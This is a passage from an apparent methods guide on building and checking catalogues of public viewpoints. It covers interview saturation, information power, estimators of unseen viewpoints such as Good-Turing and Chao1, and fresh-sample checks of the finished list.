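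## Knowing that a viewpoint exists and understanding it

A list can pass a check against a hundred new survey replies even if its builder barely understands the entries. For example, a coder can match replies to the entry "opposes the death penalty on religious grounds" without learning which religious grounds people have in mind or what punishment they would accept instead.

In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) measured how much longer it takes to understand an idea than to learn that it exists. In their terms, researchers reach code saturation when further interviews produce no new codes, and meaning saturation when further interviews add nothing to their understanding of existing codes.

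### Twenty-five interviews about HIV care

The interviews were about why patients at an Atlanta clinic for military veterans stay in HIV care or drop out. Researchers spoke for about an hour each with 16 patients who had stopped attending and then with nine who still came.

To assess code saturation, Hennink and colleagues read 25 interview transcripts in order and logged every new code and every change to a code's definition. Of the 45 codes they ended up with, 24 appeared in the first interview and 41 (91%) had appeared by the ninth. By then they had also made 92% of their changes to definitions. They had set no threshold in advance, but on these grounds they placed code saturation at nine interviews. When they simulated a random order, 87% of the codes appeared by the ninth interview, so the order made little difference.

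To assess meaning saturation, they chose nine codes central to the study and traced each through all 25 transcripts, noting every new aspect, or dimension, that a patient described. The dimensions of "time", for example, included travelling, waiting and taking time off work. A code reached meaning saturation at the last interview that added a dimension. Some of the codes were concrete, like "time", and others were conceptual, covering attitudes, feelings or judgements.

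| Code | Type | Dimensions in all | Found by interview 9 | Last interview to add one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel well | Concrete | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Enough medication | Concrete | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Time | Concrete | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Comfort with virus | Conceptual | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Work commitments | Concrete | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Not a death sentence | Conceptual | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Disclosure | Conceptual | 13 | 10 | 17 |
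| HIV stigma | Conceptual | 21 | 9 | 24 |
| Responsibility for health | Conceptual | 18 | 12 | 25 (never saturated) |
| **Total** | | **101** | **73** | |

After nine interviews, the researchers had identified 91% of their codes but only 72% of the dimensions of these nine codes. They had heard about stigma from friends, at work and in medical treatment, but not yet about stigma from partners or family, or about patients who stigmatised themselves.

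Hennink and colleagues conclude that researchers can understand concrete codes within nine interviews, while conceptual codes take 16 to 24 interviews or never reach saturation. The table includes one exception of each kind. The concrete code "work commitments" gained a dimension at the thirteenth interview, and the conceptual code "comfort with virus" gained none after the ninth. Codes that came up in many interviews were no quicker to understand than rarer ones. Nine codes are too few to establish either pattern, but they show that a common idea can take many interviews to understand.

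The figure of 24 is probably too low. "HIV stigma" counts as saturated only because the last interview added nothing to it, even though each of the three interviews before that added something. A less common code can also look saturated when the later patients don't mention it.

The nine patients who still attended the clinic added just one new code but ten new dimensions. A researcher who counted only codes might have concluded that interviewing them added almost nothing. The gap between the two kinds of saturation depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the codes, since they could have made "workplace stigma" and "family stigma" separate codes instead of dimensions of one code.

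### What a brief entry leaves out

The table below compares the entry on religious opposition to the death penalty with an invented fuller version.

| Part of the entry | Brief version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes the death penalty | The state should not execute murderers |
| Main reason | Religious grounds | Only God has the right to decide when a life ends |
| Supporting reason | None | An execution takes away the time in which a murderer might repent |
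| Condition | None | Some holders would accept an execution if no prison could keep other people safe |
| Disagreements among holders | None | Whether the same reason rules out killing in war, and how to read passages of scripture that prescribe death |

The Catholic Church's 1997 catechism accepted execution if it was the only way to protect people from an attacker, and Pope Francis removed that exception in 2018. A Catholic who holds the earlier view and one who holds the later view could both oppose every execution in the United States today, yet disagree about execution in a country without secure prisons.

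Suppose a model's answer mentions that some people oppose the death penalty for religious reasons. This matches the brief version completely but matches only the position in the fuller version, because it doesn't say what the religious reasons are. Another answer might explain that religious opponents think scripture forbids all killing. This also matches the brief version, but it is arguably worse, because it attributes that belief to people who accept killing in war and would reject it. A judge needs the fuller version to notice the error, however much credit the scoring method gives for a mention.

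Learning more about an entry can also lengthen the list. If the builder interviews more religious opponents, some may say their main reason is that a murderer might repent. That is a separate viewpoint under the rule "a policy plus its main reason", although the brief entry did not distinguish it. Disagreements about war or prisons can stay inside the existing entry because they change neither the policy nor the main reason.

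### A test of depth for each entry

An entry needs accounts from several people who came to the view independently, because one person's account can't show which of their reasons others share. Suppose 30% of the people who hold a viewpoint would give a particular reason for it. A random sample of three has a 66% chance of including someone who gives that reason, a sample of five has 83%, and a sample of nine has 96%. The people chosen shouldn't all belong to the same congregation or campaign, because they may be repeating the same sermon or leaflet.

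Nine holders of a rare viewpoint are hard to find. If 1% of people hold a viewpoint, a random sample of 300 will include only three of them on average. The builder can find more through organisations, or by asking known holders to suggest people outside their own circle. This purposive sampling does no harm here because the aim is to understand the viewpoint, and the random sample has already measured how common it is.

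The entry should then give the reasons people hold the viewpoint, the conditions they attach to it and where they disagree. Nelson's *Using conceptual depth criteria* (2017) proposed a similar test for grounded theory because a saturation point is hard to define. According to the University of Washington's *Saturation slides* (2023), Nelson's criteria include a range of evidence for each concept, complex connections between concepts, subtlety, resonance with existing literature, and the ability to stand up to testing outside the study.

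Most of these suit a catalogue. A builder who can explain how "only God may end a life" differs from "it is wrong to take a life" understands the connection between two entries. But a viewpoint may be too new or obscure for anyone to have written about it, so the builder shouldn't mark an entry down for lacking support in the literature.

People who hold the viewpoint also have to accept the wording as their own, so the builder should show them the draft, as with a merged entry. Some will agree just to be polite, so it helps to offer two versions that differ in one condition and ask which is closer to their view. If holders want opposite corrections, the builder has found either a disagreement to record or two viewpoints to separate.

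An entry that fails this test should stay on the list. A viewpoint with one known holder still exists, and a builder who removed it would repeat the mistake of counting only shared beliefs. The builder can mark the entry as known but poorly understood, so that nobody uses it to judge the finer points of an answer.

### The case against saturation

Some qualitative researchers doubt that anyone can run out of new things to find. Braun and Clarke are psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which the researcher's codes keep changing as their reading of the material deepens. In *To saturate or not to saturate?* (2021), they argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already formed in a transcript. In their view, new interpretations are always possible, so there is no finite set of themes to exhaust, and deciding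 when to stop is a matter of judgement.

Braun and Clarke find Hennink and colleagues more careful than others who have measured saturation, but think Hennink's team still treats meaning as something already in the data. Braun and Clarke also doubt that the codes labelled conceptual are very conceptual. Their example is from a later study of diabetes, where the code "denial" included a remark that people "just don't want to admit" having the disease. A coder can label that remark with little interpretation, and they suggest that such codes make saturation easier to reach.

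The HIV study offers some evidence for their view of how researchers make codes. Hennink and colleagues created the code "not a death sentence" only after the ninth interview. When they traced it back, they found three of its dimensions in the first interview. They had needed later interviews to see the significance of what the first patient said.

In *A Pragmatic Definition of the Concept of Theoretical Saturation*, Low (2019) calls a point at which no new information emerges "a logical impossibility", because anyone who reanalyses old data will find something new. Low would keep the term "saturation" but have researchers ask instead whether their explanation is robust, which includes explaining how and why something happens, accounting for cases that don't fit, and making sense in light of earlier research.

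Other critics object mainly to how researchers and journals use the term. In *‘Unsatisfactory Saturation’*, O'Reilly and Parker (2013) describe a reviewer who criticised one of their papers for not mentioning saturation. The paper used conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to one another, which favours small collections of recordings and has its own standards of quality. O'Reilly and Parker argue that journals shouldn't require saturation of every qualitative method. They think a study that hasn't reached saturation has not fully explored its subject, but its findings can still be valid.

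Such requirements may encourage empty claims. Hennink and colleagues cite a review of 220 focus-group studies by Carlsen and Glenton. Among the studies that explained their sample size, 83% cited saturation, and some claimed to have reached it while keeping to a preset sample size. Saunders and colleagues cite another review, which found that sample sizes in interview studies are often multiples of ten. This pattern would be unlikely if researchers usually stopped interviewing when they heard no new ideas.

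Saunders and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of the word. The last column of the table applies them to a catalogue.

| Kind of saturation | What the researcher has reached | Equivalent in a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The categories of a theory are fully developed | More holders add nothing to an entry's reasons and conditions |
| Inductive thematic | No new codes or themes appear | No new viewpoints appear |
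| A priori thematic | The material has enough examples of codes chosen beforehand | Every entry has enough holders |
| Data | New material repeats what earlier material contained | The interviewer keeps hearing familiar answers |

They find elements of all four in Hennink and colleagues' approach. A builder can reach one kind without the others, for example by hearing familiar answers all week while someone coding the transcripts in fine detail still finds new viewpoints. This is a good reason to specify what has stopped appearing, but it doesn't show that nothing ever stops appearing.

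Guidance for researchers is becoming more sceptical of saturation. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (2025), written for researchers, editors and reviewers, lists ten misperceptions, including the idea that qualitative research requires saturation.

### Information power

Many critics of saturation prefer the concept of information power, which Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) proposed in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. Information power depends on five factors, and the table shows how they apply to two tasks in building a catalogue.

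| Factor | Fewer people needed if | More people needed if | Listing all views on car-free streets | Understanding one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the study | It is narrow | It is broad | Broad | Narrow |
| Specificity of the sample | Participants closely fit the topic | Few of them do | Low, because the views are still unknown | High, because every participant holds the view |
| Established theory | It guides the study | The study has none | Usually none | Usually none |
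| Quality of dialogue | It is strong | It is weak | Weak in a written survey | Strong in a good interview |
| Analysis | It examines a case in depth | It compares many cases | Many cases | A few cases in depth |

Information power is low on all five factors for finding viewpoints and high on four of them for understanding a viewpoint. The framework therefore supports using a large sample to find viewpoints and a small number of long interviews to understand each one.

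But information power can't show that a list is complete. *Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* (2025), a study in a high-secure hospital, describes information power as an alternative for studies that don't need an exhaustive description. A catalogue of viewpoints needs one, at least at its chosen level of detail. The five factors also don't give a number of interviews, so two researchers can apply them to the same study and reach different answers.

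Researchers often mix saturation and information power. *Expatriate Nurses’ Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation* (2026) rejects saturation and uses information power to judge that 17 nurses were enough, but then reports that the last three interviews produced no new codes. It also gives its comparison across cases as one reason the sample was large enough, although Malterud and colleagues' framework treats such comparison as a reason to interview more people. *Municipal officials’ subjective distress in coordinating with the national government* (2026), an interview study of officials involved in the clean-up after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, uses information power to assess saturation. Braun and Clarke recommend information power but admit that part of its appeal is a "seductively concrete" name that may satisfy reviewers.

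### How far the objection reaches

Braun and Clarke make a strong case against any claim to have exhausted what people mean. In the HIV study, the last interview added a dimension to "responsibility for health", and a researcher with different interests could probably find more in the same 25 transcripts. A builder therefore shouldn't call an entry's explanation complete. A claim such as "nine independent holders accepted this wording" is easier to defend.

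The argument is weaker against a claim that a list includes nearly every position on a fixed question. Once the builder has set the level of detail and the entries, a coder only has to decide whether each reply gives a policy and main reason already on the list. Although the builder invented the entries, the coder can still count the replies that fit none of them, just as census statisticians can count the workers who fit none of the occupational categories they invented.

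A new interpretation of a reply doesn't necessarily add an entry, either. Someone rereading residents' complaints about street closures might detect a distrust of the council that nobody mentioned. Low is right that old material can keep producing such insights, but the distrust would belong in the catalogue as a new viewpoint only if residents gave it as their reason.

Calling a complete list "a logical impossibility" is therefore too strong, although the objection becomes stronger as the list divides viewpoints more finely. No interview could add a third position to a list that contains only "close more streets" and "do not close more streets". At the other extreme, if any difference between two people counted as a new viewpoint, almost every interview would lengthen the list. O'Reilly and Parker similarly note that data are never truly saturated because each life is unique, but they accept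 that a focused question can set limits within which a researcher can reach saturation.

Braun and Clarke also allow that a judgement of "no new" might be warranted if the questions are fairly structured, the answers are concrete, the participants are similar and come from one setting, and the codes are broad and capture obvious meanings. A catalogue of stated policies and reasons, built by asking everyone the same question, can meet most of these conditions. It can't meet the requirement for similar participants, but the builder can still ask how many people hold a position missing from the catalogue.

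The concession also assumes a realist view of meaning, in which people's opinions exist before a researcher studies them. But some residents will have no opinion about street closures until an interviewer asks. The builder can avoid most of this problem by claiming only that the list covers what residents would say if asked this question in this way.

Two builders can follow the same rule and draw up different lists of viewpoints, so a claim of completeness always applies to one particular list. To test how much the builder matters, two teams could write lists separately, and then each could sort the same hundred new replies using its own list. If both teams can place nearly all the replies, the claim holds for both lists, even if their entries differ. If one team can place 99 and the other only 90, the second list probably lacks a viewpoint that the first includes.

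A coder can also make a list look complete by broadening its entries. Hennink and colleagues broadened their codes' definitions 23 times and never narrowed one. "Too sick", for example, first meant a passing illness such as flu and later included the accumulated exhaustion of living with HIV. After the sixth interview, they added only seven new codes but broadened definitions eight times. Broader definitions suit a study of patients' experiences, but in a catalogue they can hide new viewpoints inside old entries. In the final check, the builder should therefore count a reply as a new viewpoint if it would fit an entry only after the entry was reworded.

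## Estimating how many viewpoints are missing

The number of viewpoints voiced by only one or two people is the best clue to how many are missing. Suppose a team asks 60 randomly chosen residents for their main view on car-free streets and hears nine viewpoints, held by 24, 14, 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 people. If the team had found nearly every viewpoint, even the rarer ones would probably have come up several times. Two came up only once, so others about as rare may not have come up at all.

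Ecologists estimate the number of species a survey missed in this way, and statisticians have applied the method to vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample and each different word as a species. They used the words that appear only rarely in those writings to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 more that don't appear there at all.

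### The unseen share

The Good–Turing estimate gives the unseen share, the chance that the next person adds a new viewpoint:

Unseen share ≈ singletons ÷ people sampled = 2 ÷ 60 = 3.3%

Good (1953) published the formula in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing. According to Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, Turing devised the method during World War II to estimate the frequencies of rare elements in German ciphers. He never published it. Good later admitted that all he remembered of Turing's proof was that it involved cards or urns.

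Shuffling the 60 interviews into a random order shows why the formula works. Each person is equally likely to come last, and the last person adds a new viewpoint only if nobody else in the sample holds it. Two of the 60 people hold such a viewpoint, so the chance is 2 ÷ 60. The chance for a sixty-first person is nearly the same, but slightly lower because 60 interviews come before that person instead of 59.

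This argument requires no assumption about how many viewpoints exist or how common they are. But the estimate is rough when there are few singletons, as there will be if the catalogue is nearly complete. Good noted that his results apply better the more singletons there are. The two singletons in the example could easily have been none or four, and with none, the estimate would be zero even if the list were incomplete. When singletons are scarce, the bound from a run of replies with nothing new is a safer figure to publish.

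A builder can also use Good–Turing to decide whether to ask a language model for more answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to a model's repeated answers to one prompt, grouped by meaning. Under a simple assumption about how unequal the groups are, ten answers can be expected to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four meanings. The unseen share here describes only what the model might write next, so it is no guide to what residents think.

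### The number of missing viewpoints

An unseen share of 3.3% could consist of one missing viewpoint or twenty very rare ones. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number. If n is the number of people, f₁ the number of viewpoints with one holder and f₂ the number with two:

Chao1 = viewpoints found + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the example, that is 9 + (59 ÷ 60) × 4 ÷ 4, or about 10.

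When the 60 interviews are shuffled, the chance that the last person repeats a viewpoint heard only once before is 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%, because four people hold a viewpoint that exactly one other person shares. Two viewpoints have been heard once, so an estimated 3.3% of the population holds each one. Viewpoints that nobody voiced are probably rarer, on average, than those that one person voiced. If the missing viewpoints together are held by 3.3% of people, and a typical one by no more than 3.3%, at least one must be missing. The factor (n − 1) ÷ n is a small correction.

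Other versions give a lower figure. A common variant for small samples replaces f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 9.3. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes an estimate by Darroch and Ratcliff, who divide the number found by the share of the population already covered. Here that is 9 ÷ (1 − 2/60), which is also 9.3. This method assumes that missing viewpoints are as common, on average, as those already found, so its estimate will usually be too low.

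Chao and colleagues show that Chao1 is nearly unbiased if the singletons and the missing viewpoints are about equally common, and too low on average otherwise. In any one sample, it can also be too high by chance. Their variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 20 viewpoints here. The table shows how much the estimate depends on a few people and a few coding decisions.

| Sample | Viewpoints found | With one holder | With two holders | Unseen share | Chao1 |
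|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 60 people | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.0 |
| One person from a viewpoint with two holders doesn't reply | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5.1% | 13.4 |
| The only holder of a viewpoint doesn't reply | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.7% | 8.2 |
| A coder splits the viewpoint with three holders into three | 11 | 5 | 2 | 8.3% | 17.1 |
| A coder merges both singletons into more common viewpoints | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 7.0 |

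One missing reply can change the estimated total number of viewpoints from 10 to 13 or 8. The estimated unseen share stays between 1.7% and 5.1%, and is usually more reliable than the total.

The city described earlier, where five viewpoints cover 97% of residents and six others have 0.5% each, is a hard case for Chao1. A random sample of 60 might include many holders of each common viewpoint and one holder each of two rare ones. Because no viewpoint is held by exactly two people in the sample, the formula's last term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2, and the estimate is 8 viewpoints, when the true number is 11. The estimated unseen share is 3.3%, reasonably close to the true 2%. The conditions suit Chao1 because the rare viewpoints are all equally common, but the sample is too small.

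### People who voice several viewpoints

So far we have assumed that each person holds one viewpoint. In a long interview, one person may express several, such as wanting protection for the main road, exemptions for carers and better buses. Ecologists can either count individual animals or record which species occur in each plot of land. They call the plot records incidence data, and Chao and Colwell (2017) discuss an estimator for such data called Chao2. Here each person corresponds to a plot and each viewpoint to a species.

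Chao2 has the same form as Chao1, and n is still the number of people, even when each person voices several viewpoints. Here f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of viewpoints that exactly one person and exactly two people voiced. Suppose 60 people voice 25 different viewpoints, including six that only one person voiced and four that exactly two people voiced. Chao2 gives 25 + (59 ÷ 60) × 36 ÷ 8, or about 29 viewpoints in total.

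A viewpoint counts once per person, however often that person returns to it. If a resident complains about parking three times and nobody else mentions it, parking is still a singleton. Counting all three remarks would make it look well established and lower the estimate of how many viewpoints are missing.

If 60 people voiced six singletons (viewpoints that only one person mentioned), the next person will add 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1, new viewpoints on average. To estimate the chance that the next person adds anything new, the builder should divide the number of people who voiced at least one singleton by 60. That chance is about 10% if six different people supplied the singletons, and about 3% if two people supplied three each. Dividing the six singletons by the total number of viewpoint mentions would instead estimate the chance that the next mention is new.

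The same arithmetic can be applied to Francis and colleagues' study of relatives of people with Paget's disease, which met their stopping rule after 17 interviews. Nine of the beliefs came from only one relative each, so an eighteenth relative would have added about 0.5 new beliefs (9 ÷ 17). This is only a rough guide because the researchers hadn't sampled at random, but it suggests that about two more interviews would have produced another belief.

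Guest and colleagues object that probability theory is poorly suited to interviews, partly because someone who voices one theme may also hold another. Chao2 addresses that reason, but not their related point that people may hold a theme without mentioning it.

### Two independent lists

When nobody has counted how many people hold each viewpoint, two separately compiled lists can provide an estimate of how many viewpoints are missing. Suppose one team finds 20 viewpoints, another finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 viewpoints.

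Estimated total = 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

The first team found 12 of the second team's 18 viewpoints, or two-thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all the viewpoints, the first team probably found about two-thirds of the total. The first team listed 20 viewpoints, so the total would be about 30. The two lists together contain 26 different viewpoints, so about four would be missing from both.

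The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same views. For example, if neither team interviewed anyone who works at night, views that only night workers hold appear on neither list, and the estimate is 30 whether there are fifteen such views or none.

Teams also tend to find the same popular viewpoints, even if both can reach everyone. Suppose there are 50 viewpoints. Ten are so common that both teams are certain to hear them, and the other 40 are rare. The first team hears ten of the rare ones and the second hears eight. By chance, about 10 × 8 ÷ 40 = 2 of these will be the same. The lists again have 20 and 18 entries with 12 in common, so the formula gives 30, although 24 viewpoints are missing from both lists. If the teams know which viewpoints are common, they can estimate the number of rare ones separately as 10 × 8 ÷ 2 = 40, but this estimate is very uncertain because the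 overlap is only two.

Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, found the same error in practice. They analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits or things that mothers do. For fruits, the first two people's lists gave an estimated total of 45, but the full group of 33 named 62.

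The formula can also give too high a figure if the teams deliberately recruit different people, or if whoever compares the lists fails to recognise paraphrases. If three of the 12 shared viewpoints go unrecognised because the teams worded them differently, the estimate rises from 30 to 40.

Two different methods are less likely to miss the same viewpoints than one method used twice. *Eliciting patient-important outcomes through group brainstorming* compared three brainstorming sessions with interviews of 89 patients from the same population. The researchers had continued interviewing until they judged the interviews saturated, yet any two of the sessions together produced more outcomes that mattered to patients than all 89 interviews did. A single session found between 63% and 87% of the outcomes that the three sessions produced together. When interviews seem to have stopped producing new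 viewpoints, someone building a catalogue could therefore learn more from a group discussion than from another interview.

### Trials on surveys and interviews

Tran and colleagues (2017) applied a statistical model to answers from a large survey with open-ended questions. According to Guest and colleagues, the study used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random samples by computer, to predict how many themes further participants would add. Tran and colleagues then tested whether researchers could use the slope of the predicted curve to decide when to stop recruiting. The slope is the number of new themes expected from each additional participant, so a team can weigh it against the cost of recruiting one more.

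According to Weller and colleagues, each participant beyond the first 50 would add less than one new theme in Tran and colleagues' model. That is a lenient test of saturation, since a list that gains 0.9 themes per person is still growing quickly. Tran and colleagues assumed that themes occur independently of one another. Weller and colleagues contrast this with Lowe and colleagues' finding, from two real examples, that people's answers weren't independent and that saturation might never be reached. Lowe and colleagues suggested aiming for a chosen share of the themes instead. For example, finding 90% of themes with an average prevalence of 20% would take 36 people.

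*Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods*, a companion study by Tran's team, estimated how slowly a survey runs out of themes by repeatedly drawing random samples from an earlier study of the burden of medical treatment on patients. After 30 patients, the next one had a 32% chance of adding a new theme. The chance was 24% after 50 patients and 12% after 100. Samples of 150 contained 92% of the original study's themes, and the researchers concluded that larger samples had almost certainly reached saturation. Missing the other 8% may matter for a catalogue that gives every viewpoint equal weight. The original study may also have missed themes, which the 92% would not include.

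Weller and colleagues tested several models on their 28 sets of lists. They first fitted a curve to the number of new items from each person and defined saturation as the point where the next person would add less than one new item. The median saturation point was 75 people, and only five of the 28 sets had reached saturation. Extending the curve indefinitely gave a total of 53 fruits, fewer than the 62 that people had already named. A model that allowed some fruits to come to mind more readily than others gave 73. For fabrics, the same change raised the estimate from 210 to 753.

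Estimates also differed between groups that answered the same question. When 24 people wrote down every holiday they could think of, they named 62 between them, and the estimated total was 100. Another 23 people named 90, and the estimate was 200. Weller and colleagues caution that such an estimate describes how a particular sample answers, rather than how many holidays or fruits there are.

Keeping only the first three items on each person's list reduced the median number of people needed for saturation from 75 to 16. Brief answers mostly contain the items everybody thinks of first, so a survey that asks each resident for one main view can have few singletons and still miss many secondary reasons. Interviewers can easily check for these by asking "anything else?"

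### How the estimates go wrong

All of these estimates depend on a random sample, which researchers rarely have. In the 100 published surveys that Tran's team reviewed for the companion study, 85% of researchers used a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to recruit. Suppose 45 of the 60 residents in the first example belong to one residents' association, and both singletons come from the other 15. The estimated unseen share is still 3.3% for the whole sample, but it is zero for the association's members and 13% for everyone else. The 3.3% then depends mostly on how many members the team recruited.

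A builder can detect this problem by calculating the unseen share separately for each recruitment route, or by noticing that new viewpoints arrive in bursts whenever the team switches routes. With only two singletons, both could fall among the 15 outsiders by luck, which would happen about 6% of the time. A purposive sample usually has the opposite bias, because a team that seeks out people with unusual views will collect many singletons and so overestimate how many residents hold a viewpoint missing from the list.

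Sim, Saunders and colleagues object to statistical formulas that treat themes as things a researcher can count, in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* A fixed list of entries answers much of that objection, but the estimate still depends on how the builder divided viewpoints into entries. In the table, splitting one viewpoint into three adds two entries to the list and seven to the estimated total, because Chao1 squares the number of singletons.

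*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how splitting paraphrases into separate groups can inflate an estimate. Its software grouped short pieces of text by the words they shared. At the finer of two settings, nearly every piece formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next piece would form a new group stayed near 100% however many the researchers collected. The paper treats its estimates as upper limits because software that recognised paraphrases would have merged some of the groups.

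If a coder splits viewpoints too finely, the proportion of singletons stays high as the sample grows. It can also stay high because people keep raising new ideas, which is why the steady growth of De Paoli and Mathis's codebook was hard to interpret. The builder can tell these causes apart by reading the singletons side by side. If many are the same idea in different words, the coder has split too finely. Recalculating the estimate with broader categories shows how much difference this makes.

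Merging is harder to notice because it makes the catalogue look more complete. If a coder merges both singletons in the table into larger entries, the estimated unseen share falls to zero. Discarding every viewpoint that only one person voiced has the same effect, as does using clustering software that doesn't allow groups of one. A reader should be suspicious of a sample in which many viewpoints are held by two or three people and none by only one. The builder should keep the original replies so that somebody else can recount them.

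These figures cover only people in the sampling frame. A survey of residents can have no singletons and still miss what delivery drivers think. To check, the builder has to sample the drivers. If drivers' views were like residents', with an unseen share of 3.3%, we would expect only about 0.4 of 12 randomly chosen drivers to voice a viewpoint missing from the list. If three of them did, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the estimate for residents would clearly not apply to drivers.

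## Checking the list with people who did not supply it

No calculation on residents' replies can reveal a view that only delivery drivers hold, because the replies would be the same whether or not the drivers held it.

Nothing done after collection can fill the gap either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that training a model on people's choices can't recover options that researchers never elicited, and that recalibrating a model's answers can't add options missing from them.

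### The fresh-sample check

The main check is to show the finished list to new people and count those who can't find their own position on it.

1. Freeze the list, including its wording and grain, and date it.
2. Recruit people who contributed nothing to it, partly by a route the builder hasn't used before.
3. Ask each person what they want and why, in their own words.
4. Show them the list in random order beside their own answer. Ask them to choose the entry that states their position and main reason, or to write their own.
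5. Give the write-ins to two judges who didn't build the list. Working separately, they decide whether each one rewords an existing entry, states no position, or is new.
6. Publish the counts, the judges' disagreements and the write-ins themselves.

The open question comes first because a list changes what people say. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote in the 2008 presidential election. Of the people who heard a list of five issues and could name another, 8% did, while 43% of those who answered without a list named something outside the five. The 43% may overstate what the list missed, because some of those people might have preferred a listed issue on reflection. Only 35% of people volunteered the economy without the list, but 58% chose it when it was offered. Showing people both their own answer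 and the list lets them decide which they prefer.

If a catalogue covers sixty questions, asking every one in open form would exhaust respondents. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend a less demanding method that the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed in 1966. Everyone chooses from the list, and a random few then explain their choice. If two out of twenty describe a position that their chosen entry doesn't state, perhaps a tenth of everyone who chose an entry settled for the nearest one.

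Another option is to ask people how well an entry fits their view. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) used GPT-4o to turn the views of 100 Americans on abortion into five statements. A new sample of 100 rated how well each statement captured their own view, from 0 to 6. The researchers then matched each participant to one statement, with 20 people per statement, and only one person had rated their match below 3 ("well"). The median rating for all ten statements participants saw, including five from a simpler method, was 2, so they weren't just being polite.

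But the model was prompted to write statements that a whole group could accept, leaving out anything a member fundamentally disagreed with. People can rate such a statement highly even if it omits their main reason. A high rating is therefore weaker evidence for a catalogue than a person confirming that an entry states both the policy they support and their reason for it.

### Reading the result

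Here is an invented result from 100 randomly chosen residents:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Chose an entry | 84 |
| Wrote their own, and both judges matched it to an entry | 6 |
| Wrote something that states no position | 5 |
| Wrote their own, and the judges disagreed about whether it was new | 2 |
| Wrote their own, and both judges called it new | 3 |

Three people out of 100 have no place on the list, which gives an estimate of 3% and a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true share were 0.6%, three or more such people would turn up only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.5%, three or fewer would turn up about 2.5% of the time. In a city of 200,000 adults, the list could therefore be missing the views of anywhere from 1,200 to 17,000 people. (The earlier bound of 7.6% for three new replies in a hundred is lower because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

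A larger sample narrows the interval. Twelve unplaced people out of 400 is also 3%, but the interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%. The estimate also depends on how the judges classify answers. Treating the two disputed answers as new would raise the count to five out of 100, with an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%.

If all three people want closures to begin after the morning deliveries, that position has about 3% support and would probably pass a 1% floor. If they want three different things, each position has only one known supporter, and the builder may need a follow-up survey before applying the inclusion rule.

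The builder can't add the three positions and then report that all 100 people fit, because those people have now supplied part of the list and no longer count as a fresh sample. To claim an upper figure below 8.5%, the builder would need to check the list with new people.

### Two samples, reported separately

A fresh random sample of residents leaves out drivers from outside the city, and it tends to miss people who don't like surveys. In an American health survey described by Singer and Couper, about a third of the households that said they weren't interested never took part, while only a tenth of those that said they were too busy gave a final refusal. A second sample recruited in the same way will probably miss the same people.

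The builder therefore needs another sample from groups that the original search probably missed. Say they recruit 20 delivery drivers, 20 night-shift workers and 20 wheelchair users. Nine of the drivers, two of the night-shift workers and one of the wheelchair users can't find their position on the list.

Pooling these 60 people with the 100 residents would give 15 unplaced out of 160, or 9.4%. That figure doesn't describe any actual population, and it depends on how many drivers the builder recruited. If the targeted sample had 200 people and the same rate of write-ins, the pooled figure would be 14%. Even the 20% for the targeted sample alone combines drivers and wheelchair users, whose rates differ.

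Wu and Bodhwani explain that such figures can be combined only if the groups don't overlap, together make up the whole population, and are each weighted in proportion to their size. These three groups meet none of those conditions. Some drivers work nights, and many aren't residents.

The targeted sample is a search, not an estimate, so a single new position from it is worth investigating, however few people hold it.

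### Two checks of ValuePrism

People checking the same list can give very different results depending on what researchers ask them. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, and the researchers checked it in two ways.

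| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online workers, three for each entry | 612 Americans, recruited with an effort to include marginalised groups |
| Material | About 3,000 situations | 100 situations with 683 entries |
| Question about each entry | Is it relevant, sensible and reasonable, even if you disagree? | Do you personally agree with it? |
| Result | All three workers approved 91% of entries | People agreed 81% of the time |
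| Question about gaps | Tick a box if something is missing, and describe it | Do you have an opinion or perspective that the entries don't represent? |
| Result | Suggestions 0.35% of the time | A missing perspective 30% of the time |

The lists look almost complete on the first check alone, but those workers were paid to grade entries, and reporting a gap meant extra typing. They also had to think of missing views that anyone might hold, whereas people in the second check only had to notice that their own view was missing.

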